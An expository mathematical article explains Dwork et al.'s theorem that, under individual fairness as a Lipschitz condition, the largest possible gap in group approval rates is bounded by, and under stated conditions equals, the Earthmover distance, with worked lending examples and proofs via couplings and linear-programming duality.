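# When individual fairness implies group fairness: the Earthmover-distance theorem of Dwork et al.

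## Two ideas of fairness and how each is defined

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of computer science that studies how automated decisions treat people, including who gets a loan or a job interview and who sees which advertisement. Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of a fair procedure without settling on one (Procaccia and de Raaij, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, 2026). Much of the debate concerns two ideas. Group fairness compares groups, for example by checking whether women and men get loans at the same rate. Individual fairness compares people two at a time and requires, for example, that two applicants who are alike in the ways that matter for a loan have about the same chance of getting it.

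A procedure can meet either standard and fail the other. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) defined individual fairness mathematically and asked when it implies group fairness. They proved that a procedure that is fair to individuals must treat two groups nearly alike if the groups are close together, as measured by the Earthmover distance.

### The setting

Dwork and colleagues started from an August 2010 Wall Street Journal report on how the card company Capital One decided which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its website. A tracking network collected data on each visitor's browsing, location and shopping, and assigned the visitor to one of 66 market segments. One segment, "White Picket Fences", consisted of people aged 25 to 44 with children and a median household income just over $50,000. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding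 members of minorities toward worse credit offers.

Deleting race from the data does not remove the risk of discrimination, because months of browsing history can still reveal a person's race. Dwork and colleagues call such traces redundant encodings. They argue that a fair procedure has to consider group differences, because the same fact about a person can mean different things in different groups. This is the awareness in their title, "Fairness Through Awareness."

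The formal model has a set $V$ of individuals and a set $A$ of outcomes, which in the simplest case has two members, such as "approve" and "deny". A randomised classifier assigns each person $x$ a probability $\mu_x(a)$ of each outcome $a$, and a random draw then decides the outcome. If a lender's classifier gives an applicant called Ann a 0.70 chance of approval, she has a 0.30 chance of denial.

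The vendor, here the lender, wants people classified and supplies a loss function $L(x,a)$, which gives the vendor's loss when person $x$ gets outcome $a$. A second party, the data owner, holds the personal data and computes the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the fairness requirement. Dwork and colleagues wanted the protection to hold whatever the vendor does with the results. They trust the data owner, and they concede that the scheme fails if the data owner falsifies the data.

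### Individual fairness as a Lipschitz condition

To require that similar people get similar treatment, one needs a measure of similarity between people and another of similarity between treatments.

The similarity metric $d$ gives every pair of individuals a distance $d(x,y)$, and a small distance means that the two deserve similar treatment in the task at hand. In a metric in the mathematical sense, everyone is at distance zero from themselves, the distance from $x$ to $y$ equals the distance from $y$ to $x$, and a detour through a third person is never shorter than the direct route. The definition of individual fairness doesn't need this last property, the triangle inequality, but the theorem assumes it. Dwork and colleagues assume that the metric is given, public and open to dispute. It is specific to a task, so two people can be close for a loan and far apart for a nursing job.

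For treatments, the basic measure is the total variation distance between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{tv}(P,Q)=\frac{\sum_{a}\lvert P(a)-Q(a)\rvert}{2}$$

Suppose Ann has a 0.70 chance of approval and another applicant, Ben, has 0.62. Their chances of approval differ by 0.08, and so do their chances of denial, so the total variation distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.08. With two outcomes, the distance always equals the difference in the probability of either one. With more outcomes, it is the largest difference between the two people's chances of landing in a set of outcomes, across all possible sets. Procaccia and de Raaij give an example in which one user's chances of three outcomes are 0.10, 0.21 and 0.69 and another's are 0.11, 0.20 and 0.69, so the distance between their treatments is 0.01.

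Individual fairness then says that for every pair of individuals

$$D_{tv}(\mu_x,\mu_y)\le d(x,y)$$

This is called the Lipschitz condition, after the mathematical term for a function whose output cannot change faster than its input. If $d(\text{Ann},\text{Ben})=0.10$, their chances can differ by at most 0.10, so 0.70 and 0.62 satisfy the condition but 0.70 and 0.55 do not.

The condition rules out most sharp cutoffs. US lenders commonly use a credit score of 620, on a scale from 300 to 850, as the cutoff for their better loans. If a lender approves everyone at 620 and nobody at 619, two almost identical applicants receive treatments at distance 1. If the metric is the difference in score divided by 550, the length of the scale, these applicants are at distance 0.0018, and the chance of approval may rise by no more than that with each point. The model therefore needs randomised classifiers,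 which allow the chance of approval to change gradually with the score.

Some classifier always satisfies the condition, since the vendor can give everyone the same chances, but that classifier is usually poor as measured by the loss function. Suppose the lender loses 1 if it denies Ann, 1 if it approves Ben, and nothing otherwise. Without a fairness requirement, it approves Ann, denies Ben and loses nothing. At $d=0.10$, Ann's chance of approval can exceed Ben's by at most 0.10, so the average loss per applicant cannot fall below 0.45. The lender reaches that minimum if it gives Ann a chance of 1 and Ben 0.9, but also if it gives Ann 0.1 and Ben 0, because the metric limits only the difference between their chances. Finding the best classifier that satisfies the condition is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

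A later decision based only on the outcomes cannot make the treatment of two people more different than it already was. For example, if the tracking network assigns visitors to segments in a way that satisfies the condition, and the card company chooses its offers by segment alone, the offers satisfy it too.

Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so a metric used with it must be scaled so that very different people are at a distance close to 1. Dwork and colleagues therefore also consider a stricter measure, $D_\infty$, the logarithm of the largest ratio between two people's chances of the same outcome. Ann and Ben's chances of denial are 0.30 and 0.38, and the logarithm of their ratio is about 0.24. If the distance between Ann and Ben is 0.10, their treatment is allowed under total variation but not under $D_\infty$. The Lipschitz condition below uses total variation distance unless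 $D_\infty$ is named.

### Statistical parity and the three cases against it

For a group $S$, let $\mu_S(a)$ be the average of $\mu_x(a)$ over its members, which is the rate at which the group receives outcome $a$. Two groups $S$ and $T$ have statistical parity if these rates agree for every outcome. They have parity up to $\epsilon$ if

$$D_{tv}(\mu_S,\mu_T)\le\epsilon$$

With two outcomes, the left-hand side is the parity gap, the difference between the groups' approval rates. If Ann were the only member of $S$ and Ben the only member of $T$, the gap would be 0.08. In larger groups, the averages can hide large differences between individuals. If Ann has a 0.9 chance of approval and a second member of $S$ has a 0.1 chance, while Ben and a second member of $T$ each have a 0.5 chance, both groups average 0.5. Parity then holds exactly, even though Ann's and Ben's chances differ by 0.4.

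Dwork and colleagues rejected parity as a sufficient definition of fairness because of three cases. In each case, the groups get the outcome at equal rates, but the choice of which members get it is unfair.

Dwork et al. call one failure of parity reduced utility. Suppose the most talented students in a minority $S$ study engineering and the less talented study finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An employer who knows only the majority's habits hires from finance. If half of each group studies finance, the employer picks half of each group and parity holds, but it picks the less talented half of $S$. Procaccia and de Raaij show the same pattern with eight people, two qualified and two unqualified in each group. Their classifier accepts the qualified pair in one group and the unqualified pair in the other, so both groups have an acceptance rate of one half.

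The employer may never notice the error because, as Dwork pointed out in a 2016 Quanta Magazine interview, *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair*, a rule of this kind looks accurate overall when the majority is so much larger. If $S$ is a tenth of the population, the employer is right about 90% of people and wrong about every member of $S$. A good similarity metric would reveal the error because it would place an engineer from $S$ close to a financier from the majority. If the distance between them is 0.05, an employer who is certain to hire the financier must give the engineer at least a 0.95 chance of being hired.

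In the self-fulfilling prophecy, a vendor deliberately chooses unqualified members of $S$ so that their failure will justify turning the group away later. Dwork and colleagues admit that this behaviour is senseless, but parity does not prevent it. They also describe a more ordinary variant, reported by a colleague, in which some firms have auditors who count the minority candidates invited to interview, but the firms take less care to invite the best ones. They note that a vendor who picks members of $S$ at random, while choosing carefully among everyone else, unintentionally produces the same bad record. Suppose half of each group is qualified and the firm interviews a fifth of each. If it selects well in the majority and at random in $S$, all its majority interviewees are qualified, but only about half of those from $S$ are.

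Parity for a group does not guarantee parity for parts of the group, and subset targeting exploits this. An advertiser can show a product to members of $S$ who are likely to want it and to an equal share of outsiders who almost certainly do not. Exposure satisfies parity, but nearly all the clicks come from $S$. Dwork and colleagues give a harsher example in which HIV-positive people are the protected group. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of them have AIDS. A classifier places everyone with AIDS in one category, along with 5% of HIV-negative people, so HIV-positive and HIV-negative people enter the category at the same rate. A company that refuses to serve this category excludes everyone with AIDS but loses only 5% of its HIV-negative customers.

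These cases are good evidence that parity is not enough, but they are not evidence that unequal rates are harmless, and Dwork and colleagues did not use them that way. They also don't show that the Lipschitz condition always does better. The condition blocks the first two abuses if the metric correctly matches qualified members of $S$ with qualified people elsewhere. Dwork and colleagues asked whether it also hides sensitive facts from advertisers better than parity does, but left the question open.

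### Why ask when parity follows

Despite the three cases, parity still has the advantage of neutralising redundant encodings. If the groups receive every outcome at the same rate, then no trace of group membership in the data, however many there are, has made the rates differ. Parity also matters legally, because Dwork and colleagues observe that the ultimate test for discrimination in financial products may rest on outcomes. A lender with a faultless metric could therefore still have to answer for unequal approval rates.

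Individual fairness does not guarantee equal rates. Dwork's example in Quanta Magazine is college admissions by test score. If two groups perform very differently on the test, a single threshold will admit them at different rates. What one would like to know in advance is how large the gap can get. Dwork and colleagues therefore defined the worst-case bias between $S$ and $T$ as the largest parity gap that any two-outcome classifier can produce while satisfying the Lipschitz condition:

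$$\text{bias}(S,T)=\max_{\mu}\;\mu_S(\text{approve})-\mu_T(\text{approve})$$

The maximum is taken over all individually fair classifiers, so it includes any that a vendor designs to favour one group. If this worst-case bias is small, enforcing individual fairness is enough to ensure approximate parity.

### What an outcome reveals about group membership

Proposition 3.1 of the paper lists two consequences of parity up to $\epsilon$. One is that for any set of outcomes $O$, the probability that the outcome is in $O$ differs between the groups by at most $\epsilon$. This is correct because total variation distance is the largest such difference over all sets of outcomes.

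The other concerns the reverse inference, from outcome to group. In the printed formula, Dwork and colleagues state that among people who receive an outcome in $O$, the share belonging to $S$ and the share belonging to $T$ differ by at most $\epsilon$. This is false, as a counterexample shows. If $S$ has 100 people, $T$ has 900, and 30% of each group is approved, parity is exact and $\epsilon=0$. But the approved are 30 people from $S$ and 270 from $T$, so their shares are 0.1 and 0.9, which differ by 0.8.

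Equal group sizes make the formula correct only when parity is exact. If a classifier approves 20 of 1,000 people in $S$ and 10 of 1,000 in $T$, the parity gap is only 0.01, but two thirds of the approved people are from $S$.

A correct version compares a group's share among recipients with its share of the population. Suppose $S$ and $T$ together make up the whole population, $S$ is a fraction $\pi$ of it, and the two groups land in $O$ at rates $p_S$ and $p_T$. Bayes' rule gives

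$$\Pr(S\mid O)-\pi=\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{\Pr(O)}\,(p_S-p_T)$$

Under exact parity the right-hand side is zero, so seeing the outcome does not change the probability that a person belongs to $S$, which stays at 0.1 in the example of the 1,000 people. Dwork and colleagues are therefore right to say that the outcome provides no information about membership. The formula beside this statement is wrong, but the theorem does not depend on it.

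Under approximate parity, the shift is at most $\pi(1-\pi)\epsilon/\Pr(O)$, which can be large when the outcome is rare. In the example with 20 and 10 approvals, only 1.5% of people were approved, so a gap of 0.01 moved the share of $S$ from one half to two thirds.

A small parity gap limits how accurately someone can guess group membership from the decision, across approvals and denials combined. In *Provably Fair Representations*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) use the balanced error rate, which is the average of the guesser's error rates on the two groups. If the guesser assigns approved people to the more often approved group and denied people to the other, the parity gap equals one minus twice this rate. When the two groups are equally likely, a gap of $\epsilon$ therefore means that even the best guesser is right at most $(1+\epsilon)/2$ of the time. With the 20 and 10 approvals,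 that is 50.5%, barely better than chance, because nearly everyone is denied and a denial gives almost no information about group membership.

### Couplings and the Earthmover distance

The remaining definition, the Earthmover distance, measures how far apart two groups are. It treats each group as a heap of earth spread over the possible kinds of people, with more earth where the group has more members. Each heap weighs 1 in total, whatever the group's size. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where the work of moving earth from $x$ to $y$ is the amount moved times $d(x,y)$.

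A plan for the move is a coupling. It pairs members of $S$ with members of $T$, in fractions if necessary, so that the pairs use up each group exactly. If $S$ has two members and $T$ has three, each member of $S$ carries a weight of 1/2 and each member of $T$ a weight of 1/3, so at least one person in $S$ has to split their weight between several partners. Formally, with $S(x)$ and $T(y)$ for the weights, a coupling is a table of nonnegative numbers $h(x,y)$ such that

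$$\sum_{y}h(x,y)=S(x),\qquad \sum_{x}h(x,y)=T(y)$$

Its cost is $\sum_{x,y}h(x,y)\,d(x,y)$, the average distance between partners, and the Earthmover distance $d_{EM}(S,T)$ is the lowest cost that any coupling achieves.

Suppose loan applicants have either weak or strong credit, with distance 0.5 between a weak and a strong applicant and distance 0 between applicants of the same kind. In $S$, 60% are weak and 40% are strong. In $T$, 40% are weak and 60% are strong. One coupling pairs every weak member of $S$ with a strong member of $T$ and every strong member of $S$ with a weak member of $T$, so the average distance between partners is 0.5. A better coupling pairs applicants of the same kind as far as possible. This matches 80% of each group at distance 0 and pairs the remaining 20% of $S$, all weak, with strong members of $T$, for an average distance of $0.2\times0.5=0.1$. No coupling can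 do better, because $T$ has enough weak members for only 40% of $S$, and the other 20% who are weak must have strong partners. The Earthmover distance is therefore 0.1. If weak and strong applicants were 0.9 apart, the distance between the same two groups would be 0.18.

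## The theorem: the Earthmover distance bounds the gap between groups

Dwork and colleagues proved that the worst-case bias, which is a maximum over classifiers, never exceeds the Earthmover distance, which is a minimum over ways of pairing people. The two are equal if no two people are more than 1 apart under the metric. A data owner who knows the metric and the make-up of the groups can therefore work out the largest possible gap before any vendor asks for a classifier.

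### A lender with three credit bands

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into low, middle and high credit bands, at positions 0, 0.3 and 0.6 on a scale. The distance between two applicants is the difference between the positions of their bands. Applicants in the same band are therefore at distance 0, and a low-band applicant is 0.6 away from a high-band one. The groups $S$ and $T$ have these shares in each band:

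| Band | Position | Share of $S$ | Share of $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| High | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Under the Lipschitz condition, everyone in a band must have the same chance of approval. Three numbers therefore describe any individually fair classifier: the chances $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ in the low, middle and high bands. Neighbouring bands may differ by at most 0.3, and the low and high bands by at most 0.6. The approval rate of $T$ minus that of $S$ is

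$$(0.3p_1+0.3p_2+0.4p_3)-(0.5p_1+0.3p_2+0.2p_3)=0.2\,(p_3-p_1)$$

Since $p_3-p_1$ is at most 0.6, the gap is at most 0.12. The gap reaches this limit when the approval chances are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, which give approval rates of 33% for $T$ and 21% for $S$.

The formula for the worst-case bias subtracts the rate of $T$ from the rate of $S$, but it also covers gaps that favour $T$, because a lender can swap approvals and denials without changing how differently it treats any two people. After the swap, the chances of approval are 1, 0.7 and 0.4, and the lender approves 79% of $S$ and 67% of $T$. The worst-case bias is 0.12 in either direction.

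A lender can produce this gap by minimizing its losses, without disliking $S$. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and the lender loses 1 for each low-band applicant it approves, 1 for each high-band applicant it denies, and nothing in the middle band. It would prefer to approve nobody in the low band and everybody in the high band, but the Lipschitz condition keeps the two approval chances within 0.6 of each other. Because the low band holds 40% of all applicants and the high band 30%, the same error rate causes a larger total loss in the low band. The lender therefore does best by approving nobody in the low band and 60% of the high band. This forces the middle band's approval chance to be 0.3, which produces the worst-case gap.

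The Earthmover distance between the groups is also 0.12. A coupling can pair 30% of each group within the low band, 30% within the middle band and 20% within the high band, all at distance 0. It pairs the remaining 20% of $S$, who are in the low band, with the remaining 20% of $T$, who are in the high band, at distance 0.6, so the average distance is $0.2\times0.6=0.12$.

*Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) gives a formula for positions on a line, which confirms that no coupling has a smaller average distance. The formula compares the share of each group that lies below each point. Between positions 0 and 0.3, these shares are 0.5 for $S$ and 0.3 for $T$. Between 0.3 and 0.6, they are 0.8 and 0.6. To get the Earthmover distance, we multiply the gap between the shares in each interval by the interval's length and sum the results: $0.2\times0.3+0.2\times0.3=0.12$.

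### Why two outcomes are enough

The definition of worst-case bias covers only classifiers with two outcomes, but the tracking network in the Capital One case had 66 market segments. In Lemma 3.1, Dwork and colleagues showed that for an individually fair classifier with any number of outcomes, the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of outcomes is at most the two-outcome worst-case bias.

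The proof merges the outcomes into two. Let $A_S$ be the set of outcomes that $S$ receives at a higher rate than $T$. A new classifier reports only whether a person's outcome falls in $A_S$. Two facts complete the argument:

- The new classifier is still individually fair. Two people's chances of landing in $A_S$ differ by no more than the total variation distance between their original treatments.
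- The new classifier has the same gap. Since $A_S$ contains exactly the outcomes that favour $S$, the difference $\mu_S(A_S)-\mu_T(A_S)$ equals the total variation distance between the groups.

Suppose the lender can deny an application, offer a small loan or offer a full loan, with these chances:

| | Denial | Small loan | Full loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low band | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Middle band | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
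| High band | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average in $S$ | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Average in $T$ | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The treatments of the low and middle bands are 0.2 apart, those of the middle and high bands 0.3, and those of the low and high bands 0.5, so the classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Members of $S$ get both denials and small loans more often than members of $T$, so $A_S$ consists of these two outcomes. After the merger, a person either gets a full loan or doesn't. In $S$, 84% don't get one, compared with 74% in $T$, a gap of 0.10. The total variation distance between the groups' average outcome distributions before the merger is also 0.10, and both values are within the limit of 0.12.

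The lemma also holds for the stricter measure $D_\infty$. If each of one person's chances is at most a fixed multiple of another person's corresponding chance, then any sum of the first person's chances is at most the same multiple of the corresponding sum for the other.

### The statement

We can compute the Earthmover distance with a linear program. The unknowns are the entries $h(x,y)$ of the coupling, and the program minimises $\sum_{x,y}h(x,y)\,d(x,y)$ subject to the equations that define a coupling. The lending example has nine unknowns, one for each pair of bands, one from $S$ and one from $T$, and six equations, one for each group's share of each band.

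Theorem 3.3 of Dwork and colleagues has two parts. If $d$ is a metric, then

$$\text{bias}(S,T)\le d_{EM}(S,T)$$

If, in addition, $d(x,y)\le 1$ for every pair of people, then $\text{bias}(S,T)\ge d_{EM}(S,T)$, and so

$$\text{bias}(S,T)= d_{EM}(S,T)$$

The upper bound holds for every individually fair classifier. The equality means that at least one such classifier has a gap of exactly this size, so no smaller bound would hold for all of them.

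### Proving the upper bound with a coupling

The upper bound has a short proof. Dwork and colleagues remarked that it is "not difficult to argue directly" from couplings but did not write the argument out. Take any individually fair classifier and any coupling $h$ of the two groups, and write $p(x)$ for the chance that $x$ is approved. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mu_S(\text{approve})-\mu_T(\text{approve})
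&=\sum_{x}S(x)\,p(x)-\sum_{y}T(y)\,p(y)\\
&=\sum_{x,y}h(x,y)\,p(x)-\sum_{x,y}h(x,y)\,p(y)\\
&=\sum_{x,y}h(x,y)\,\bigl[p(x)-p(y)\bigr]\\
&\le\sum_{x,y}h(x,y)\,d(x,y)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition of a group's approval rate as an average over its members. The second replaces each person's weight with the total weight of the pairings that include that person, which is equal by the definition of a coupling. The third rewrites the difference between the two group averages as an average of the differences between partners. Applying the Lipschitz condition to each pair gives the last line.

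The final sum is the cost of the coupling. The inequality holds for every individually fair classifier and every coupling, so the largest possible gap between the groups is at most the lowest coupling cost, which is the Earthmover distance.

In the lending example, the optimal coupling pairs 80% of each group with applicants from the other group in the same band. The applicants in each of these pairs have identical chances of approval, so they add nothing to the gap. The other 20% of pairs match a low-band applicant with a high-band one. Their chances differ by at most 0.6, so the gap between the groups is at most $0.2\times0.6=0.12$.

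A poor coupling also gives a valid bound, but a looser one. Pairing the members of $S$ and $T$ at random gives an average distance of 0.282 between partners, which proves that the gap is at most 0.282. This bound is well above the real maximum. An auditor who cannot find the best coupling for a large population can therefore still use a reasonable one to bound the gap.

### Proving equality with linear programming

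The remaining step is to show that some individually fair classifier has a gap as large as the Earthmover distance. This is already clear in the lending example, because the chances 0, 0.3 and 0.6 produce a gap of 0.12 and one coupling has an average distance of 0.12. For the general case, Dwork and colleagues used the duality of linear programs. Every linear program that maximizes a quantity has a dual, a second linear program that minimizes an upper bound on that maximum. When the maximum exists, the lowest bound equals it.

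Finding the worst-case bias is a linear program whose unknowns are the approval chances:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bias}(S,T)=\max_{p}\;&\sum_{x}\bigl[S(x)-T(x)\bigr]\,p(x)\\
\text{subject to}\;&p(x)-p(y)\le d(x,y)\ \text{ for all } x,y\\
&0\le p(x)\le 1
\end{aligned}$$

The constraint on $p(x)-p(y)$ applies to each pair in both orders, so it limits the difference in either direction.

**Removing the upper limit on the chances.** The maximum stays the same if $p(x)$ can be any nonnegative number, even one above 1. Given any solution of this looser program, we can subtract its smallest value from everyone's value. Both groups' averages fall by the same amount, so the gap doesn't change. Some person $z$ now has the value 0, and every other person $x$ has a value of at most $d(x,z)$, which is at most 1. The new values are therefore probabilities, so they are also a solution of the original program.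 Only this step needs the condition that distances never exceed 1.

**Building the dual.** Now give each constraint $p(x)-p(y)\le d(x,y)$ a nonnegative weight $f(x,y)$, multiply the constraint by its weight and add up the results:

$$\sum_{x,y}f(x,y)\,\bigl[p(x)-p(y)\bigr]\le\sum_{x,y}f(x,y)\,d(x,y)$$

On the left, each person's chance $p(x)$ appears with a plus sign in some terms and a minus sign in others. If the weights satisfy

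$$\sum_{y}f(x,y)-\sum_{y}f(y,x)=S(x)-T(x)\quad\text{for every }x$$

then the left-hand side is exactly the gap between the groups, and the right-hand side is an upper bound on it. The dual program looks for the weights that make this bound as low as possible. By duality, the lowest bound equals the largest gap.

Dwork and colleagues first wrote this condition with "at least" in place of the equals sign, because the approval chances cannot be negative. They then argued that an optimal solution must satisfy it with equality. In fact every solution does. Each side sums to zero over all people, so the left-hand side cannot be larger than the right for anyone.

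We can read the weight $f(x,y)$ as the amount of earth moved from $x$ to $y$. The condition on the weights then means that the earth leaving $x$, minus the earth arriving there, equals the surplus of $S$ over $T$ at $x$. The bound is the total transport cost, so the dual of finding the most unequal classifier is finding the lowest-cost way to turn one group into the other.

Unlike a coupling, a flow can move earth through intermediate people. In the lending example, one possible flow moves 0.2 from the low band to the middle band and another 0.2 from the middle band to the high band. It costs $0.06+0.06=0.12$, the same as moving 0.2 directly from low to high. By the triangle inequality, a direct move never costs more than a detour, so replacing every detour with a direct move doesn't raise the cost. Earth then moves only from people with a surplus to people with a deficit, and whatever the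 groups have in common stays in place at no cost, so the result is a coupling. Conversely, every coupling satisfies the condition on the weights. The minimum cost is therefore the same for flows and couplings (Lemma 3.2 of the paper), and the worst-case bias equals the Earthmover distance.

The printed proof of the upper bound in Dwork et al. contains a minor error. It treats a flow as a feasible solution to the program that defines the bias, when the flow is a feasible solution to that program's dual. The proof works with this correction.

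### Approval chances as prices

Peyré and Cuturi use a story about shipping to explain the duality and the meaning of the unknowns in the two programs. A firm has to move goods from warehouses to factories. A contractor offers to do the job for a collection price at each warehouse and a delivery price at each factory. The firm accepts only if, for every route, the two prices add up to no more than the cost of shipping along that route. Under this condition, the contractor's total bill cannot exceed the cost of the firm's cheapest plan, and the contractor's best prices make the bill equal to that cost.

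In the fairness setting, the members of $S$ are the warehouses, the members of $T$ are the factories, and $d$ is the shipping cost. The collection price at $x$ is the approval chance $p(x)$, and the delivery price at $y$ is $-p(y)$, a refund. The firm's condition for each route becomes $p(x)-p(y)\le d(x,y)$, which is the Lipschitz condition, and the contractor's bill becomes the parity gap. The highest bill the firm will accept therefore corresponds to the largest parity gap that individual fairness permits.

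The shipping problem normally needs two sets of prices, but Fahli and Galichon (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport in Economics* that one set is enough here because of the triangle inequality. They interpret the remaining function as the price of a good in different places. The prices in two places cannot differ by more than the cost of moving the good between them. In the lending example, the "price" rises by 0.3 from one band to the next, exactly the cost of the move.

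This one-function version is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which dates from 1958. For any two distributions on a metric space,

$$d_{EM}(S,T)=\max_{g}\;\sum_{x}S(x)\,g(x)-\sum_{x}T(x)\,g(x)$$

where the maximum is over all functions $g$ with $|g(x)-g(y)|\le d(x,y)$. The values of $g$ can be any real numbers, whereas approval chances have to lie between 0 and 1. Apart from this restriction, the right-hand side is the definition of worst-case bias. Most of the mathematics in Theorem 3.3 is therefore decades older than the paper. The new step was to see that a fairness requirement for individuals has the form of this constraint, so that a known theorem about transport also limits the gap between groups.

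Duality also helps to identify the worst classifiers, through a property called complementary slackness, which Fahli and Galichon describe. A classifier with the largest gap must use the whole permitted difference between any two people whom an optimal coupling pairs. In the lending example, one optimal coupling pairs the low band with the high band, and another pairs neighbouring bands. The chances in a worst-case classifier must therefore rise by exactly 0.3 from each band to the next. For example, chances of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and of 0.4, 0.7 and 1 all produce the same gap of 0.12.

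The amounts moved show how much the largest possible gap depends on the metric. If a regulator set the low band 0.01 further from the other two, that gap would grow by $0.2\times0.01=0.002$, because 20% of $S$ has to move the extra distance.

### What "if and only if" means

Dwork and colleagues write in their introduction that the Lipschitz condition implies statistical parity "if and only if the Earthmover distance between the two groups is small". This summary of the theorem is easy to misread, because it describes what the condition guarantees for every classifier that satisfies it, not whether a particular classifier can reach parity.

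For a tolerance $\epsilon$ and distances of at most 1, every individually fair classifier has a parity gap of at most $\epsilon$ if the Earthmover distance is at most $\epsilon$. If the Earthmover distance is greater than $\epsilon$, at least one individually fair classifier has a gap greater than $\epsilon$, though others may have a much smaller gap or none.

A constant classifier, which gives everyone the same chance, is individually fair and has a gap of 0 however far apart the groups are. In the lending example the gap is $0.2(p_3-p_1)$, so every classifier that treats the low and high bands alike also has exact parity. Chances of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3 are one example, although a lender is unlikely to want them. Chances of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6 are more natural and have a gap of only 0.02.

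Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) make this mistake in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*. They report the "if and only if" correctly, but then conclude that for groups with very different features the two kinds of fairness "cannot be achieved simultaneously". This does not follow. They observe elsewhere in the paper that a model that gives everyone the same result satisfies individual fairness, and such a model also satisfies parity, which contradicts their conclusion.

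Their claim is close to a real problem, which is that parity between distant groups can greatly increase losses. The lender that loses 1 for each low-band approval and each high-band denial minimizes its loss with approval chances of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. If it must also have exact parity, it has to treat the low and high bands alike, and its average loss becomes two and a half times as large. The lender can still satisfy both kinds of fairness, but it can no longer act on the difference that matters most to it.

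The Earthmover distance in the theorem is based on the similarity metric for the task. Wu and colleagues also describe it as a distance between the groups' features, which can be very different. Suppose everyone in $S$ is an engineer, everyone in $T$ is a financier, and the metric puts each engineer at distance 0.05 from each financier because they are about equally talented. The Earthmover distance is then 0.05, so no individually fair classifier can have a gap above 0.05, even though the two groups have no field of study in common.

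### One condition for every pair of groups

The Lipschitz condition does not involve $S$ or $T$, so a data owner who enforces it once gets a bound for every pair of groups, including subgroups and groups that nobody had in mind when designing the classifier. The groups may overlap and be of any size, since the bound depends only on how their members are distributed. In a talk on the work, Moritz Hardt, one of the paper's five authors, asked which groups would receive approximately equal outcomes under a given metric.

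The bounds apply to every pair of groups at once, but one classifier need not reach all of them. Add a third group $U$ to the lending example, with shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in the low, middle and high bands. Its Earthmover distance from both $S$ and $T$ is 0.09. Approval chances of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 in the three bands approve 21% of $S$, 30% of $U$ and 33% of $T$. The gap between $S$ and $U$ is then 0.09, the largest possible, but the gap between $U$ and $T$ is only 0.03. To raise that second gap to 0.09, a lender would have to disfavour the middle band, for example with chances of 0.3, 0 and 0.3. That classifier approves 12% of $U$ and 21% of both $S$ and $T$, so it leaves no gap between $S$ and $T$.

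A group can consist of one person. If $S$ contains only Ann and $T$ contains only Ben, the only coupling pairs Ann with Ben, so the Earthmover distance is $d(\text{Ann},\text{Ben})$. The bound on the gap between the groups is then the Lipschitz condition for Ann and Ben. A classifier that satisfies the bound for every pair of groups is therefore individually fair, and by the theorem, every individually fair classifier satisfies the bound.

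Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) prove a related equivalence in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*. They start with a distribution concentrated on one person and measure how much the prediction changes when that person's features change. A predictor satisfies individual fairness with constant $L$ if and only if, for every person and every $\rho$, changing the person's features by at most $\rho$ under the metric changes the prediction by at most $L\rho$. The Lipschitz condition used here is the case $L=1$.

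## What each condition of the theorem does

The coupling proof of the upper bound in Theorem 3.3 assumes only that the Lipschitz condition holds for each pair of partners. The equality also requires the triangle inequality and distances of at most 1. If either fails, the Earthmover distance can overstate the worst-case bias. This is a mild problem, because an auditor who relies on that distance only underrates the protection that individual fairness gives. The problem is more serious when a lender replaces random draws with a cutoff or an auditor uses the wrong distance, because the actual gap can then exceed the supposed limit.

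### The triangle inequality

Suppose three applicants, $a$, $b$ and $c$, have distances $d(a,b)=d(b,c)=0.1$ and $d(a,c)=1$. These distances violate the triangle inequality, because the path from $a$ to $c$ through $b$ is only 0.2 long. Let $S$ contain only $a$ and $T$ only $c$. The only coupling pairs $a$ with $c$, so the Earthmover distance is 1. But under an individually fair classifier, the chance of approval can rise by at most 0.1 from $c$ to $b$ and 0.1 from $b$ to $a$, so the worst-case bias is 0.2. The Earthmover distance is still an upper bound on the bias, but it is five times too large. A panel that rates pairs of applicants one at a time could easily produce such distances, since nothing forces its ratings to satisfy the triangle inequality.

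Dwork and colleagues write in their first footnote that $d$ need not be a metric, only nonnegative and symmetric, with everyone at distance 0 from themselves. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, notes that their proofs still use the triangle inequality. Both remarks are correct because they concern different parts of the paper. The definition, the linear program for the best fair classifier and the upper bound all work with any such function, although the printed theorem assumes a metric throughout. The triangle inequality matters only for the equality, at the step that replaces detours with direct moves. Fleisher says most later work has kept the assumption that $d$ is a metric, and names Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020) as an exception.

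An auditor with distances that violate the triangle inequality can repair them by taking the shortest route between each pair of people, through as many others as necessary:

$$d^*(x,y)=\min\,\bigl[d(x,z_1)+d(z_1,z_2)+\dots+d(z_k,y)\bigr]$$

Every classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition for $d$ also satisfies it for $d^*$, because the permitted differences add up along the route. Every classifier that satisfies it for $d^*$ also satisfies it for $d$, because $d^*$ is never larger than $d$. The two distances therefore allow the same classifiers and have the same worst-case bias. Since $d^*$ obeys the triangle inequality, the theorem gives that bias exactly, provided no distance exceeds 1. In the example, $d^*(a,c)=0.2$.

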